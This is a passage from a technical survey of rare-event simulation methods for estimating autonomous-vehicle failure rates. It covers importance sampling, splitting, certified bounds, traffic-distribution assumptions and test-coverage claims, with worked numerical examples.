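In the cut-in example, the first round uses ordinary traffic. The worst tenth of the cut-ins have severities above 0.38, with an average of 0.55, so the next q has a mean of 0.55. In the second round, the worst tenth have severities above 1.27, with a weighted average of 1.43, which becomes the mean of q for the third round. A quarter of the third-round runs collide, and refitting q to them gives a mean of 2.17 (a rate of 0.46). This q is almost as good as the best exponential distribution. These figures assume enough runs per round to ignore chance.

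Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a chain of common ones. Before a cut-in can exceed a severity of 2, it has to exceed 0.38, 0.77, 1.15, 1.54 and 1.92. One cut-in in ten passes the first level, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on. Of those above 1.92, 61% also exceed 2, which gives

P = 0.1⁵ × 0.61 ≈ 0.0000061

The algorithm runs a batch of ordinary cases, discards the safest 90% and replaces them with copies of the remaining 10%. It then makes small random changes to the copies, following rules that keep them beyond the current level and consistent with the exposure distribution, and repeats the process at the next level. If all the cases at each level were independent, reaching a 10% error would take about 27,000 runs in total. In practice it takes more, because the copies come from a few cases and stay similar to them for a while. Importance sampling needs fewer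 runs with a good q, but the developer has to guess what shape q should have.

Like falsification, both methods need a score for each run, because they have to rank runs that did not fail.

### What the methods have achieved

*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) applied importance sampling to recorded cut-ins. Instrumented cars in Ann Arbor, Michigan, had logged 403,581 lane changes, with the gap closing in about 174,000. The researchers fitted distributions to the other car's speed, the gap and the time to collision, then used the cross-entropy method to skew the distributions for the gap and time to collision. They tested a simple model of a car with adaptive cruise control and emergency braking, not a learned controller.

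They first estimated how often the car entered a zone that reached 30 feet (9 metres) behind the other car. Plain simulation took 5,900 runs to get within 20% of the true rate with 80% confidence, while importance sampling took 364, and the two estimates converged. Importance sampling therefore needed 16 times fewer runs, but the reported speed-up is about 2,800 because it compares miles instead of runs. A closing cut-in occurred once every 7.64 miles on the road, and the simulation covered only the cut-in itself. Leaving out the miles in between accounts for a factor of about 170.

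Estimating the crash rate took 4,000 simulated miles, compared with 47 million miles of ordinary driving, a speed-up of 11,700. The speed-up for injuries was 18,600. Those 47 million miles would contain about 6.2 million closing cut-ins, which implies roughly 7 crashes per million cut-ins, close to the rate in the invented example above.

The gains shrink when more quantities vary. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) tested complete learned controllers, including one that drives from camera images and laser-scanner data. The controlled car shared a 2-kilometre stretch of Californian motorway with five vehicles driven by neural networks that had learned to imitate recorded drivers. The cross-entropy method adjusted about 500 quantities, including 404 weights in those networks, and produced 2 to 20 times as many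 dangerous runs as plain simulation.

Even that overstates the saving, because it leaves out the runs used to find q. For a controller without a camera, the search for q took 500,000 runs and the estimate another 100,000. The rarest event, a time to collision of 0.14 seconds or less, was estimated at 19.8 per million with a standard error of 8.9. Plain simulation with all 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 4.6. The search is worthwhile only for rarer events, or when a developer can reuse the same q many times.

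In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) tested openpilot, a commercial driver-assistance system from Comma AI that had driven more than 10 million miles on public roads. Each run in CARLA lasted 10 seconds, with five other vehicles and varying weather, and counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds. About 1 run in 10,000 failed, or one failure every 1,250 miles.

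Splitting reduced the variance by up to a factor of ten for the rarest events, but did worse than plain simulation for events more common than about 1 in 1,000. The researchers then trained a neural network on the failures that splitting had found and used it as q. This reduced the variance by a factor of about 100, and this time the comparison gave plain simulation the extra runs that splitting had used. They checked the results against about 160,000 plain simulation runs. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, those runs would contain about 16 failures, so the benchmark has a relative standard error of about 25%.

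The 1,250-mile figure probably doesn't describe openpilot on the road. CARLA had no radar model, although most cars with openpilot use radar, and the tests left out the monitor that switches the system off when the driver looks away. The failures were still useful to engineers. Many occurred in heavy rain or with the sun shining into the camera. In one, the vision software correctly assigned high uncertainty to the position of the car ahead, but the planner made poor use of that estimate and accelerated into the car.

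*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) deals with longer drives, in which most moments are harmless. The team used reinforcement learning to teach the surrounding traffic when to make a dangerous move, and removed the harmless moments from the training data. They tested a real automated car on motorway and urban test tracks with simulated vehicles around it, and reported that evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. This speed-up is hard to compare with the factor of 2 to 20 from O'Kelly and colleagues, which compares numbers of runs.

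Moss and colleagues could not use the cross-entropy method or splitting for their runway detector, because the detector either finds the runway or misses it and gives no score in between. They instead used a form of Bayesian optimization, with a Gaussian process to predict the combinations of distance and glide-slope angle at which the detector would fail. Each round added three new cases: one where the Gaussian process was uncertain, one near the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one inside the predicted failure region. They then computed the failure probability from the Gaussian process's predictions on a grid of 500 by 500 points, weighting each point by how likely it was in operation.

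After 999 images, 571 of them failures, the estimate was 5.8 misses per 1,000 images. Plain simulation would have found about 6 failures in the same number of images. The method's error was below 1% on three invented problems with known answers, but the detector's true miss rate is unknown. About 17,000 plain simulation runs would have been enough to check the estimate with a 10% standard error, which seems feasible when each run is a single image. The grid is also practical only with very few parameters, since using five instead of two, with 500 points per parameter, would require 31 trillion predictions.

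A newer method handles long sequences by choosing each disturbance according to the current situation, as an adaptive stress testing adversary does. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, tried it on four simulated systems with failure probabilities of 2 to 7 in 100,000. They took the true values from 10 million plain runs of each system, then gave every method 50,000 runs and repeated the comparison ten times. These are the average errors, as a share of the true value:

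| Method | Pendulum | Car at a crosswalk | Aircraft collision avoidance | F-16 ground collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 81% | 28% | 54% | 74% |
| Cross-entropy | 53% | 22% | 26% | 113% |
| Earlier reinforcement learning method | 47% | 41% | 91% | 94% |
| State-dependent sampling | 6% | 9% | 18% | 9% |

The new method was the most accurate on all four. On the F-16 model, the cross-entropy method did worse than plain simulation, so a more elaborate method is not always a safer choice.

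### When the sampling misses a kind of failure

A large error in the estimated failure rate matters less if the developer can see it. The estimate is dangerous when it is far too low and its reported error is small.

Suppose a controller has two weaknesses, both related to how fast another car moves sideways as it cuts in. This speed follows a normal distribution, and z is the number of standard deviations it is above or below the average. The controller collides if z is 4 or more, because the cut-in is too abrupt. It also collides if z is −3.5 or less, because the car drifts in so slowly that the software classifies the movement as ordinary wandering.

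| | Probability |
|---|---|
| Abrupt cut-in, z ≥ 4 | 0.000032 |
| Slow cut-in, z ≤ −3.5 | 0.000233 |
| Total | 0.000264 |

Suppose the search for q found only the abrupt failures, so the developer samples from a normal distribution centred on 4. About half of the runs fail, and 451 runs are enough for a reported error of 10%, but the estimate is about 0.000032, roughly eight times too low.

The formula is still unbiased, because over endless repetitions the slow failures would bring the average up to the right value. But under this q only about one run in 31 trillion would be a slow failure, with a weight of more than 3 billion, and no test campaign will ever be long enough to produce one. Plain simulation would have a 95% chance of producing a slow failure within 13,000 runs.

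Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that if a normal distribution has two failure regions and q covers only one, the true relative error grows exponentially as failures get rarer, while the error calculated from the runs very probably looks moderate. In their two-dimensional example with two separate ways to fail, a cross-entropy search limited to a single bell curve found only one. Its estimate of the failure probability was about 50% too low, though its calculated relative error was mostly below 5%. Splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low, and a cross-entropy search with two bell curves did well.

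The pendulum in the previous table can fall to the left or to the right. The cross-entropy method sampled falls in only one direction, and its estimates were on average 54% too low. The spread over the ten trials was only 5 percentage points, so repeating the method would have made a developer more confident in the wrong estimate.

The results of O'Kelly and colleagues may show a trace of the same problem. They compared cross-entropy with plain simulation at four danger thresholds for the camera-based controller, and the cross-entropy estimate was lower every time. At one threshold it was 190 per million against 432 per million, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. Each method's four estimates come from the same runs, so this could be chance, but a missed failure region would also produce this pattern.

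### Checks that help

The usual diagnostic is the effective sample size, which shows how many equally weighted failures the results are worth:

(Σ L)² / Σ L², summed over the failing runs

A value of 3 means that a few runs determine the estimate. In the example with two weaknesses, the value is about 82, which looks healthy because the calculation includes only failures that q has produced. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a later version of the work on certified bounds, repeats the warning that diagnostics may not detect underestimates caused by missed failures.

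Other checks bring in information from outside q:

- **Use failures from earlier searches.** A developer who had already found one slow cut-in failure by falsification could calculate its weight under q. A weight in the billions shows at once that q neglects that kind of failure.
- **Mix in ordinary traffic.** If 10% of the runs come from the exposure distribution, no weight can exceed 10. A slow failure would then appear within about 129,000 runs, with 95% probability, and the reported error would jump.
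- **Start again from somewhere else.** A search that begins with slow cut-ins, or allows q to have several peaks, may settle on different failures. If two searches give clearly different rates, at least one of them is wrong.
- **Compare with plain simulation where failures are less rare.** Norden and colleagues did this at several thresholds for the time to collision. Agreement at 1 second is some reassurance about 0.1 seconds, though a new kind of failure could still appear in between.

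None of these checks proves that q covers everything. They also can't correct the exposure distribution, which all these methods take as given.

### A certified upper bound

Arief and colleagues try to remove the danger by estimating an upper bound on the failure probability instead of the probability itself. Their method assumes that if a case fails, every case at least as extreme in all respects also fails, a property called orthogonal monotonicity.

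Suppose that a controller copes with a closing speed of 8 metres per second at a gap of 20 metres. Under the assumption, it also copes with every cut-in that has a lower closing speed and a longer gap, so a single safe run clears a whole rectangle of cases. The method builds on this in four steps:

1. Run a first batch of cases with any method, even a poor one, and mark each as safe or failing.
2. Combine the rectangles cleared by the safe runs. Everything outside them might fail, so this outer region contains every real failure.
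3. Train a neural network to separate safe cases from failures, then make it more cautious until it calls a case safe only if the case lies inside a cleared rectangle. This gives the outer region a smoother edge.
4. Find the most probable point in each part of the outer region, and sample around all of these points together.

The last step prevents the error in the earlier example because the optimizer works on the network's explicit formula and can continue until it has covered the whole region. The result is the probability of the whole outer region, which cannot be lower than the real failure probability, apart from a sampling error that the developer can control. If the network is poor, the bound is too high but still valid.

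In the two-dimensional example, the bound held every time, even though the first batch came from the cross-entropy search that had missed half the failures. Skipping the third step also gave valid bounds, but they were up to a hundred times higher. The rough edge of the rectangles creates many unnecessary points to sample around. In a test with a car following a human driver for 60 seconds, the version without the third step had 5,644 such points and the full method had 42.

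Arief and colleagues estimate that, for the same test, their method would need about 400 seconds to check whether the crash rate is below 1 in 100 million, while plain simulation would need 3.7 months. Plain simulation produced no crashes, so they had no true rate to check the bounds against. The tested car followed a simple formula. They say only that the task is close to meeting the assumption.

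The guarantee also requires normally distributed disturbances. Arief and colleagues expect it to extend to mixtures of normal distributions and other thin-tailed distributions. However, Zhao and colleagues fitted a Pareto distribution to the inverse of the gap, which has a heavy tail before they truncate it at physical limits.

Monotonicity is the harder condition for a learned controller to meet. For example, TaxiNet failed at the runway crossing, but there is no reason why every point farther along should be worse. A car might also brake hard for an abrupt cut-in but hit a gentler one that its emergency system ignores. If monotonicity doesn't hold, the method can mark a rectangle as safe after a safe run even though it contains failures, and the supposed upper bound may be too low without any warning. A failure in one case and a pass in a more extreme one are enough to disprove monotonicity,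 so a developer should look for such pairs in earlier search results before relying on the bound.

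## How the estimated failure rate depends on the assumed traffic

The failure probability P is an integral over the exposure distribution p(x). The controller and the simulator determine which cases fail, but p(x) is a curve the developer fits to recorded traffic. More runs bring the estimate closer to this integral, but if p(x) is wrong, the integral is wrong too. *TeraSim* (2025), which presents a traffic simulator, calls its crash-rate estimates unbiased but acknowledges that their accuracy depends on how well the simulated traffic represents real driving.

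In the cut-in example, the controller collides when the severity x exceeds 2, and x follows an exponential distribution with a rate of 6. Other assumptions about the traffic give very different results for the same controller in the same simulator:

| Assumed distribution of severity | Collisions per million cut-ins | Compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, rate 6 | 6.1 | 1 |
| Exponential, rate 5.4 | 20 | 3.3 times |
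| Exponential, rate 4.8 | 68 | 11 times |
| Exponential, rate 6, with a power-law tail beyond the 99th percentile | about 570 | about 90 times |

The second row raises the mean severity only from 0.167 to 0.185 per second. Importance sampling needed 1,600 runs for a 10% error, and 160,000 runs would reduce that to 1%, but they would not reveal that the rate should have been 5.4. The last row leaves the mildest 99% of cut-ins unchanged. Beyond the 99th percentile, a severity of 0.768, it replaces the exponential curve with a power law of index 3:

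P(severity > x) = 0.01 × (0.768 / x)³

### Too few observations

The standard error of an exponential rate fitted to n cut-ins is the rate divided by √n. For 100 cut-ins and a rate of 6, that is 0.6, so an error as large as the one in the second row is common. If the fitted rate is off by one standard error, P changes by a factor of about e^(12/√n), which is 3.3 for 100 cut-ins and 1.9 for the 362 that De Gelder and Op den Camp used. Reducing this factor to 1.1 requires about 16,000 cut-ins.

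The bootstrap turns this uncertainty into an interval:

1. Draw 100 cut-ins at random from the 100 recorded ones, putting each back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Fit the distribution to this new set.
3. Estimate the failure rate under the new fit.
4. Repeat many times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the estimates.

In the example, the interval would run from roughly 0.6 to 70 collisions per million cut-ins.

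Repeating the simulations 1,000 times for the third step would take a lot of computing time. *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing* (Huang, Arief and colleagues, 2019) instead reuses the old runs, multiplying the weight of each by p(x) under the new fit divided by p(x) under the old one. If the new rate is 5.4, the weight of a run in the cut-in example changes from 12e^(−5.5x) to 10.8e^(−4.9x).

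They checked the method on a problem with a known answer, the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 5 (about 0.29 per million). They fitted a normal distribution to a sample and compared two kinds of 95% interval, one based only on the scatter between simulation runs and one from the reweighted bootstrap:

| Data points used for the fit | Simulation-only intervals that contained the true value | Reweighted bootstrap intervals that did |
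|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8% | 94.3% |
| 1,000 | 6.3% | 94.4% |
| 10,000 | 19.0% | 94.9% |

The bootstrap intervals are reliable but can be very wide. With 100 data points, their average width was about 46 times the true probability. In a more realistic test, Huang and colleagues fitted exponential distributions to 12,304 recorded lane changes and ran 100,000 simulations. Including the uncertainty in the fit raised the upper limit on the crash probability by a factor of roughly 1.5.

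Reweighting can also test other traffic assumptions. In the runway example, Moss and colleagues could change the assumed mix of approach angles and add up the same grid of predictions again. But the old runs have to include enough of the cases that matter under the new assumption. If the runs come from an exponential distribution and the new p(x) has a power-law tail, a few extreme cut-ins can have enormous weights. The calculated error then becomes unreliable unless the developer caps severity at a physical limit.

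### The wrong shape

The bootstrap intervals above assume that the chosen family of curves contains the true one. With 100 cut-ins, only about one lies beyond the 99th percentile, where the exponential and power-law curves separate, so it is hard to tell from the data which family fits better.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, measured the effect of replacing one shape with another. They trained a neural network to predict a vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead and studied how far the real acceleration differed from the prediction, in standard deviations. Differences of more than 5 standard deviations were on average about 71,000 times as common as a normal distribution implies. The alternative they propose is a shifted power law:

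P(difference > σ) = (1 + σ/a)^(1/k)

Here a sets the scale, and k, which is negative, sets how slowly the tail falls. On average, this curve came within about 12% of the observed frequency.

They then simulated traffic in which every vehicle drew its accelerations from one of the two distributions. With normal distributions fitted to the German highD recordings, the simulation produced no crashes in 35.3 million miles. With the power law, it produced 3.1 crashes per million miles, compared with about 2 per million in existing crash statistics.

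Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between 3.1 and 2 crashes per million miles, but the test was probably weak. If they used the same formula for both distributions, their reported test results imply only about four crashes in the power-law simulation, which is compatible with a rate of about 0.8 to 8 per million miles. The evidence that the normal distribution gives too few crashes is much stronger than the evidence that the power law gives the right number.

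Extreme value theory offers a way to fit the tail without choosing between an exponential and a power law beforehand. The developer sets a high threshold u and fits only the cases beyond it, usually with a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(X > x | X > u) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/s)^(−1/ξ)

The scale is s, and the shape ξ determines how heavy the tail is. The tail becomes exponential as ξ approaches 0 and is a power law of index 3 when ξ = 1/3. The first and last rows of the first table differ mainly in ξ. Among 5,600 cut-ins, 56 would lie beyond the 99th percentile. If the true ξ is 0, an estimate of ξ from those 56 cases has a standard error of about 0.13, and an error of that size changes the estimated collision rate by a factor of five or more.

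*Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) notes that the method also assumes behaviour changes smoothly enough to extrapolate to events nobody has observed. That may not hold for a crash in which a driver never saw the other car, because such a crash differs from an ordinary near miss in more than how close the cars came.

Some rare events depend on the tail of the input distribution more than others. Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, studied the probability that a sum of many independent quantities exceeds a high limit. With light tails, such as the exponential, the sum usually exceeds the limit because many quantities are somewhat large. With heavy tails, one very large value is usually responsible, so a model that cuts off the tail too early misses nearly all of the probability. In their experiments with heavy tails, a bootstrap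 that only resampled the data greatly understated the uncertainty. Extreme-value fits helped but could add bias. The estimated tail index reliably identified the cases where the uncertainty was likely to be understated, so a developer can use it to decide when to collect more data.

### Conditions that occur together

A cut-in has several parameters, and fitting each one separately treats them as independent. Suppose two unfavourable conditions each occur in 1% of cut-ins. If they are independent, they occur together in 1 of every 10,000. If they come from two normally distributed quantities with a correlation of 0.5, they occur together in about 1 of every 780, or 13 times as often.

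Treating related variables as independent can make the estimated failure rate too low or too high. Rain makes roads slippery and also blurs camera images, so treating weak braking and late detection as independent makes the estimate too low. Short gaps tend to occur at low closing speeds, and ignoring this link can make the estimate too high.

A copula is a function that describes how quantities depend on each other, separately from the distribution of each one. Lotto, Nagler and Radic (2022), in *Modeling Stochastic Data Using Copulas For Application in Validation of Autonomous Driving*, built copulas from drone recordings of a roundabout and used them to generate new cases with similar dependence. *Estimating the Joint Probability of Scenario Parameters with Gaussian Mixture Copula Models* (2025) compared the usual Gaussian copula with a more flexible version on about 18 million instances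 of two scenarios, and the flexible version consistently fitted better overall. It may not fit better at the extreme values where collisions occur, because very few of the instances fall there.

### Other roads, and drivers who react to automated cars

A power law that fits one road's traffic precisely may be wrong for another road. Chen and colleagues fitted theirs separately to the six highD sites. In their fits for speeding up and braking, differences of more than 5 standard deviations occur in 0.5% of time steps at one site and 3.1% at another, about 6 times as often. Differences of more than 10 standard deviations occur 17 times as often at the second site. All six sites are on German motorways and come from one dataset, so rates could vary more between countries. Traffic also changes over the years, which the bootstrap cannot detect from old recordings.

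Other drivers may also treat an automated car differently. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, extracted 706 cut-ins in front of Waymo cars and 3,172 in front of human-driven cars from Waymo's published recordings. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of Waymo cars and 9.57 metres in front of human-driven cars, and the difference remained when they compared only cars travelling at similar speeds. But gaps of less than 5 metres made up 9.1% of the cut-ins in front of Waymo cars, compared with 14.4% of those in front of human-driven cars.

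Alhuraish and colleagues interpret the shorter typical gaps as a greater risk and recommend an extra buffer of at least 2 metres, but their speed data make the greater risk less clear. In 91% of the cut-ins in front of Waymo cars, the other car was travelling at least as fast as the Waymo car, so the gap was not closing. Only 61 cut-ins had a closing gap, too few to show whether the time to collision differed. The recordings therefore show that p(x) changes, but not whether the crash rate rises or falls.

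How other drivers react to an automated car may depend on whether they recognise it. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) describes a field experiment in which people following an automated car behaved differently only when they could identify it. How the controller drives also matters, since other drivers may cut in more often if it leaves longer gaps. A developer who retrains the controller may therefore need a new exposure distribution as well as new simulation runs.

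### Worst-case bounds

The developer can calculate the highest failure rate over a set of plausible traffic distributions instead of choosing one. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) does this for all distributions within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the data. This distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another.

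The bound depends heavily on which distributions the set includes. The exponential distributions with rates 6 and 5.4 are 0.0185 apart by this measure. A set just large enough to include the second also includes a distribution in which the most severe 1.6% of cut-ins all move up to the collision threshold. The worst case is then 16,000 collisions per million cut-ins, about 2,600 times the original estimate. If the set contains only exponential distributions with rates of at least 4.8, the worst case is 68 per million, but the bound no longer covers a power-law tail. To get a useful bound, the developer therefore has to make some assumption about the shape of the tail and defend that assumption.

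*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) measures what share of the scenario space is dangerous, which does not require an exposure distribution. This share can help compare controllers, but it is not a crash rate, and it depends on the chosen parameter ranges. In the cut-in example, half of the severities from 0 to 4 end in a collision, compared with 80% of those from 0 to 10.

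### Learning the traffic from recordings

A distribution fitted to the start of a cut-in does not describe what the drivers do next. A learned traffic model can generate their reactions at every step, but small errors accumulate over a long simulation. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) present NeuralNDE, a model designed to control these errors and reproduce real crash statistics. They trained it on recordings of a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan.

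At each step, one neural network predicts the next movements of all vehicles together. It reproduces ordinary driving well but generates far too many crashes, because its training data contain very few dangerous situations. A second network therefore corrects movements that would lead to a conflict. The simulator leaves some dangerous movements uncorrected, with a probability that Yan and colleagues tuned to match real crash statistics.

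In about 15,000 simulated hours, the model produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout. This close match results mostly from the tuning, so the simulated rate is not an independent prediction. The distributions of distances and timing in near misses also closely matched the recordings. This is probably better evidence, since Yan and colleagues do not name near misses among the statistics they used for tuning.

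The method needs detailed recordings and crash records for each kind of location, and an hour of simulated traffic took about 24 minutes to compute on a large cluster. Yan and colleagues also warn that people may drive differently around an automated car. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) takes a similar approach but uses a rule-based traffic model and adjusts the probabilities of human errors to match Michigan crash data. Both simulators can match the overall crash rate of human traffic and still give the wrong rate for a particular controller, because that controller may fail in different situations than human drivers do.

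### Checks against the road

The most convincing test would be to publish a predicted crash rate before a system's release and compare it with the system's later record on the road. There seems to be no published comparison like this, although companies may have made some privately. Zhao and colleagues compared accelerated simulation with ordinary simulation, which checks the sampling but not the traffic model. Chen and colleagues used existing crash statistics, and their automated vehicles were statistical models fitted to Waymo recordings, not Waymo's own software.

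Developers should have some of the data for such a test, because the safety standard ISO 21448 requires them to monitor a system in operation. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) gives checking the risk estimate made at release as an example of this monitoring. The paper also reviews ways to reduce road testing and finds none that could fully replace it. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 51 million miles would be enough to check a prediction to within 20% at the American rate of reported crashes. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need a little over two years to cover that distance, and its software would probably change in that time.

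A developer can test the assumed traffic by counting moderately severe cut-ins, long before the fleet has had enough crashes to measure the crash rate. Under the exponential curve with a rate of 6, about 10 in 10,000 cut-ins have a severity above 1.15. Under the power-law tail, about 30 do. A developer who records 30 in 10,000 has good reason to reject the exponential curve.

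## Stating what the tests cover

An estimated failure rate applies only to the kinds of cases the developer sampled, so an assessor needs to know what those cases were. Coverage is the share of a defined set that the tests have exercised, and the choice of set matters more than the percentage. Waymo could have run all 13,000 scenarios in its catalog and reported 100% coverage, even though the catalog lacked a quarter of the relevant events from Waymo's own road tests.

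The table lists common coverage claims, roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Claim | What has to be true | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The tests exercised every item on a list | The labels are correct, and each test really contained its item | Combinations, and anything missing from the list |
| The tests exercised every pair of parameter values | The chosen values represent the whole range | Failures that need three or more particular values |
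| The failure probability is below a limit | The runs are independent draws from real operation, the simulator's verdicts are right and the software has not changed | Failures rarer than the limit |
| Any scenario type missing from the data is rare | The recordings are independent draws from the whole ODD, and the types are well chosen | Rarer types, and unusual cases within known types |
| There is no failure anywhere in a range | The outcome changes smoothly between tested points, or a proof covers the range | Everything outside the range or the model |

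### Counting tested items

The simplest coverage claims are counts of the requirements, scenario classes, ranges of parameter values (bins) or ODD conditions tested. If a specification has 40 requirements and at least one test checks each, requirements coverage is 100%, however easy the tests were. A single drive on a clear night likewise covers the ODD condition "night".

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, use tags to describe scenarios collected from driving data and ask whether those scenarios cover all relevant aspects of the ODD. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, object that this approach relies heavily on experts and cannot detect a kind of scenario that has no tag.

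Labelling thousands of recordings by hand is expensive, so *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) has people label only a small set of scenes, using a list of 95 types of traffic conflict from an American study of everyday driving. A large vision-language model learns from these scenes and labels many more, and a small model that needs little computation learns to predict those labels from the car's processed sensor data. Errors in the labels can inflate coverage. If the small model wrongly reports a rare conflict in 0.1% of scenes, it will produce about ten false reports in 10,000 scenes, and the conflict will look covered even if it never occurred.

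Covering more situations does not always indicate better tests. Franco-Vivo (2025), in *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, simulated a car on a short straight road with one to five pedestrians. A test ended if it became "interesting", meaning that a pedestrian entered the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision. With few pedestrians, those with more sophisticated behaviour covered fewer situations because they produced an interesting test sooner.

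### Combinations of values

Suppose that a campaign varies 20 parameters, each at 5 levels. That gives about 95 trillion complete combinations, the same number as for the acceleration sequences in the falsification example. Combinatorial testing aims only to include every combination of a few parameters at a time. In pairwise testing, there are 190 pairs of parameters with 25 pairs of values each, which makes 4,750 value pairs. Each test contains 190 of them, and about 50 well-chosen tests can include them all. (The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, has an all-pairs expectation of its own, which a later section covers.)

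Pairwise testing will include rain with a low sun, but it may miss a failure that occurs only if there is also a white lorry in the next lane. Fifty tests can cover at most 57,000 of the 142,500 triples of values, or 40%. Tests can also miss failures that occur between the chosen values. Five evenly spaced cut-in gaps from 5 to 100 metres include 5 and 29 metres, but not the 20-metre gap at which controller B collides.

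According to Mühlenstädt and Bause, most coverage arguments treat factors one at a time or combine at most two or three. A more demanding target may be unachievable. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* converts the distance a road-test campaign would need into a number of scenarios, and estimates that this number is still about ten times what a developer can feasibly simulate.

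### Counting only valid runs

Tests may cover fewer conditions than the tester requested. A world model asked for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night, for example, may generate a daytime scene with no pedestrian. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts separately the conditions requested, those that occurred, and those with valid evidence after excluding duplicates and simulator artefacts. If a tester requests 100 conditions, of which 84 occur and 60 have valid evidence, the coverage to report is 60%.

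In one study, 690 (57%) of 1,219 dangerous-looking events from a traffic simulator were artefacts. When the researchers selected 100 events only to maximise coverage, they got 17 valid failures and 58 artefacts or other invalid cases. Their method, which also rewards risk and realism and penalises likely artefacts, selected 99 valid failures and no artefacts, with slightly lower coverage.

They also made 360 requests to a world-model simulator with two driving systems, and 304 produced complete runs. In one group of 15 requests, the driving system never responded, so those runs provide no evidence about its safety. Deciding what counts as valid evidence is also hard. In a check of 141 events, only 41% of the initial labels matched the reviewed ones, mainly because of disagreements about duplicates. The labels for artefacts always matched.

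WM-Cov also has a stopping rule. A campaign can end when:

- recent runs add little coverage and few new kinds of failure
- the uncertainty in the estimated failure probability is small
- artefacts are rare
- every required condition has evidence.

The first condition needs care, because a search that is stuck around one weakness also stops finding new kinds of failure.

### What failure-free runs establish

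If a controller completes 10,000 independent runs without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 cases. As with failure-free miles, the limit for any large number of runs is roughly 3 divided by that number.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence means a test this long would be failure-free at most 5% of the time if the failure rate were above the limit. That is different from a 95% probability that the controller meets the limit.

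The limit applies only to the case distribution, simulator and software version used in the tests. If one run fails, the limit rises to about 4.7 in 10,000. A developer who fixes the fault and reruns only that case cannot go back to the lower limit, because the other 9,999 results came from the old version.

The runs also have to be independent. If 10,000 runs consist of 100 scenes with 100 slight variations each, and all variations of a scene give the same verdict, the developer effectively has 100 runs and a limit of 3%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which a failure changes the chance that the next run also fails. If that chance is 90%, failures come in clusters of ten on average, and 10,000 failure-free runs support a limit of only about 0.3%.

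Poor records can also weaken a claim. A safety monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or missing a real one, and a log may record only that it failed, not which way. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively.

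### Scenario types missing from the data

Tests in every known type of scenario may still leave out types that nobody has recorded. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treat this as a coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to collect every type of coupon at least once. Their method works like this:

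1. Assign every recorded scenario to a type and calculate how often each type occurs.
2. Add an imaginary type that is missing from the data, with a chosen probability such as 1 in 10,000.
3. Draw types at random until every type, including the imaginary one, has appeared.
4. Repeat this many times and find the number of draws that was enough in, say, 99% of the repetitions.

In one example with 45 known types, ruling out a type that made up 1 in 10,000 scenarios required 46,561 scenarios. The developer had 50,000, so such a type would almost certainly have appeared. Ruling out a type ten times rarer would require 512,982.

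Whether a set of recordings looks complete depends on how finely the developer divides traffic into categories. Roßberg and colleagues used a neural network to sort recordings from the German highD dataset into 64, 128 or 253 categories. To find any category with a probability of at least 1 in 1,000, they would need 3,853 scenarios with 64 categories, 29,986 with 128 and 35,773 with 253. Their training set had 9,841 scenarios, which is enough for 64 categories but not for 128 or 253. They had also balanced the set between lane changes and ordinary driving, so its frequencies don't match those of real traffic.

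Roßberg and colleagues think their result contradicts that of Hauer and colleagues, who found that the number of types made little difference. The two results are easier to reconcile if the frequency of the rarest type determines how many scenarios are needed. One of Hauer's four examples had only 30 types, but some were as rare as 1 in 10,000, and it needed 46,007 scenarios while the other three needed about 3,000. Neither paper offers a reliable way to choose the types.

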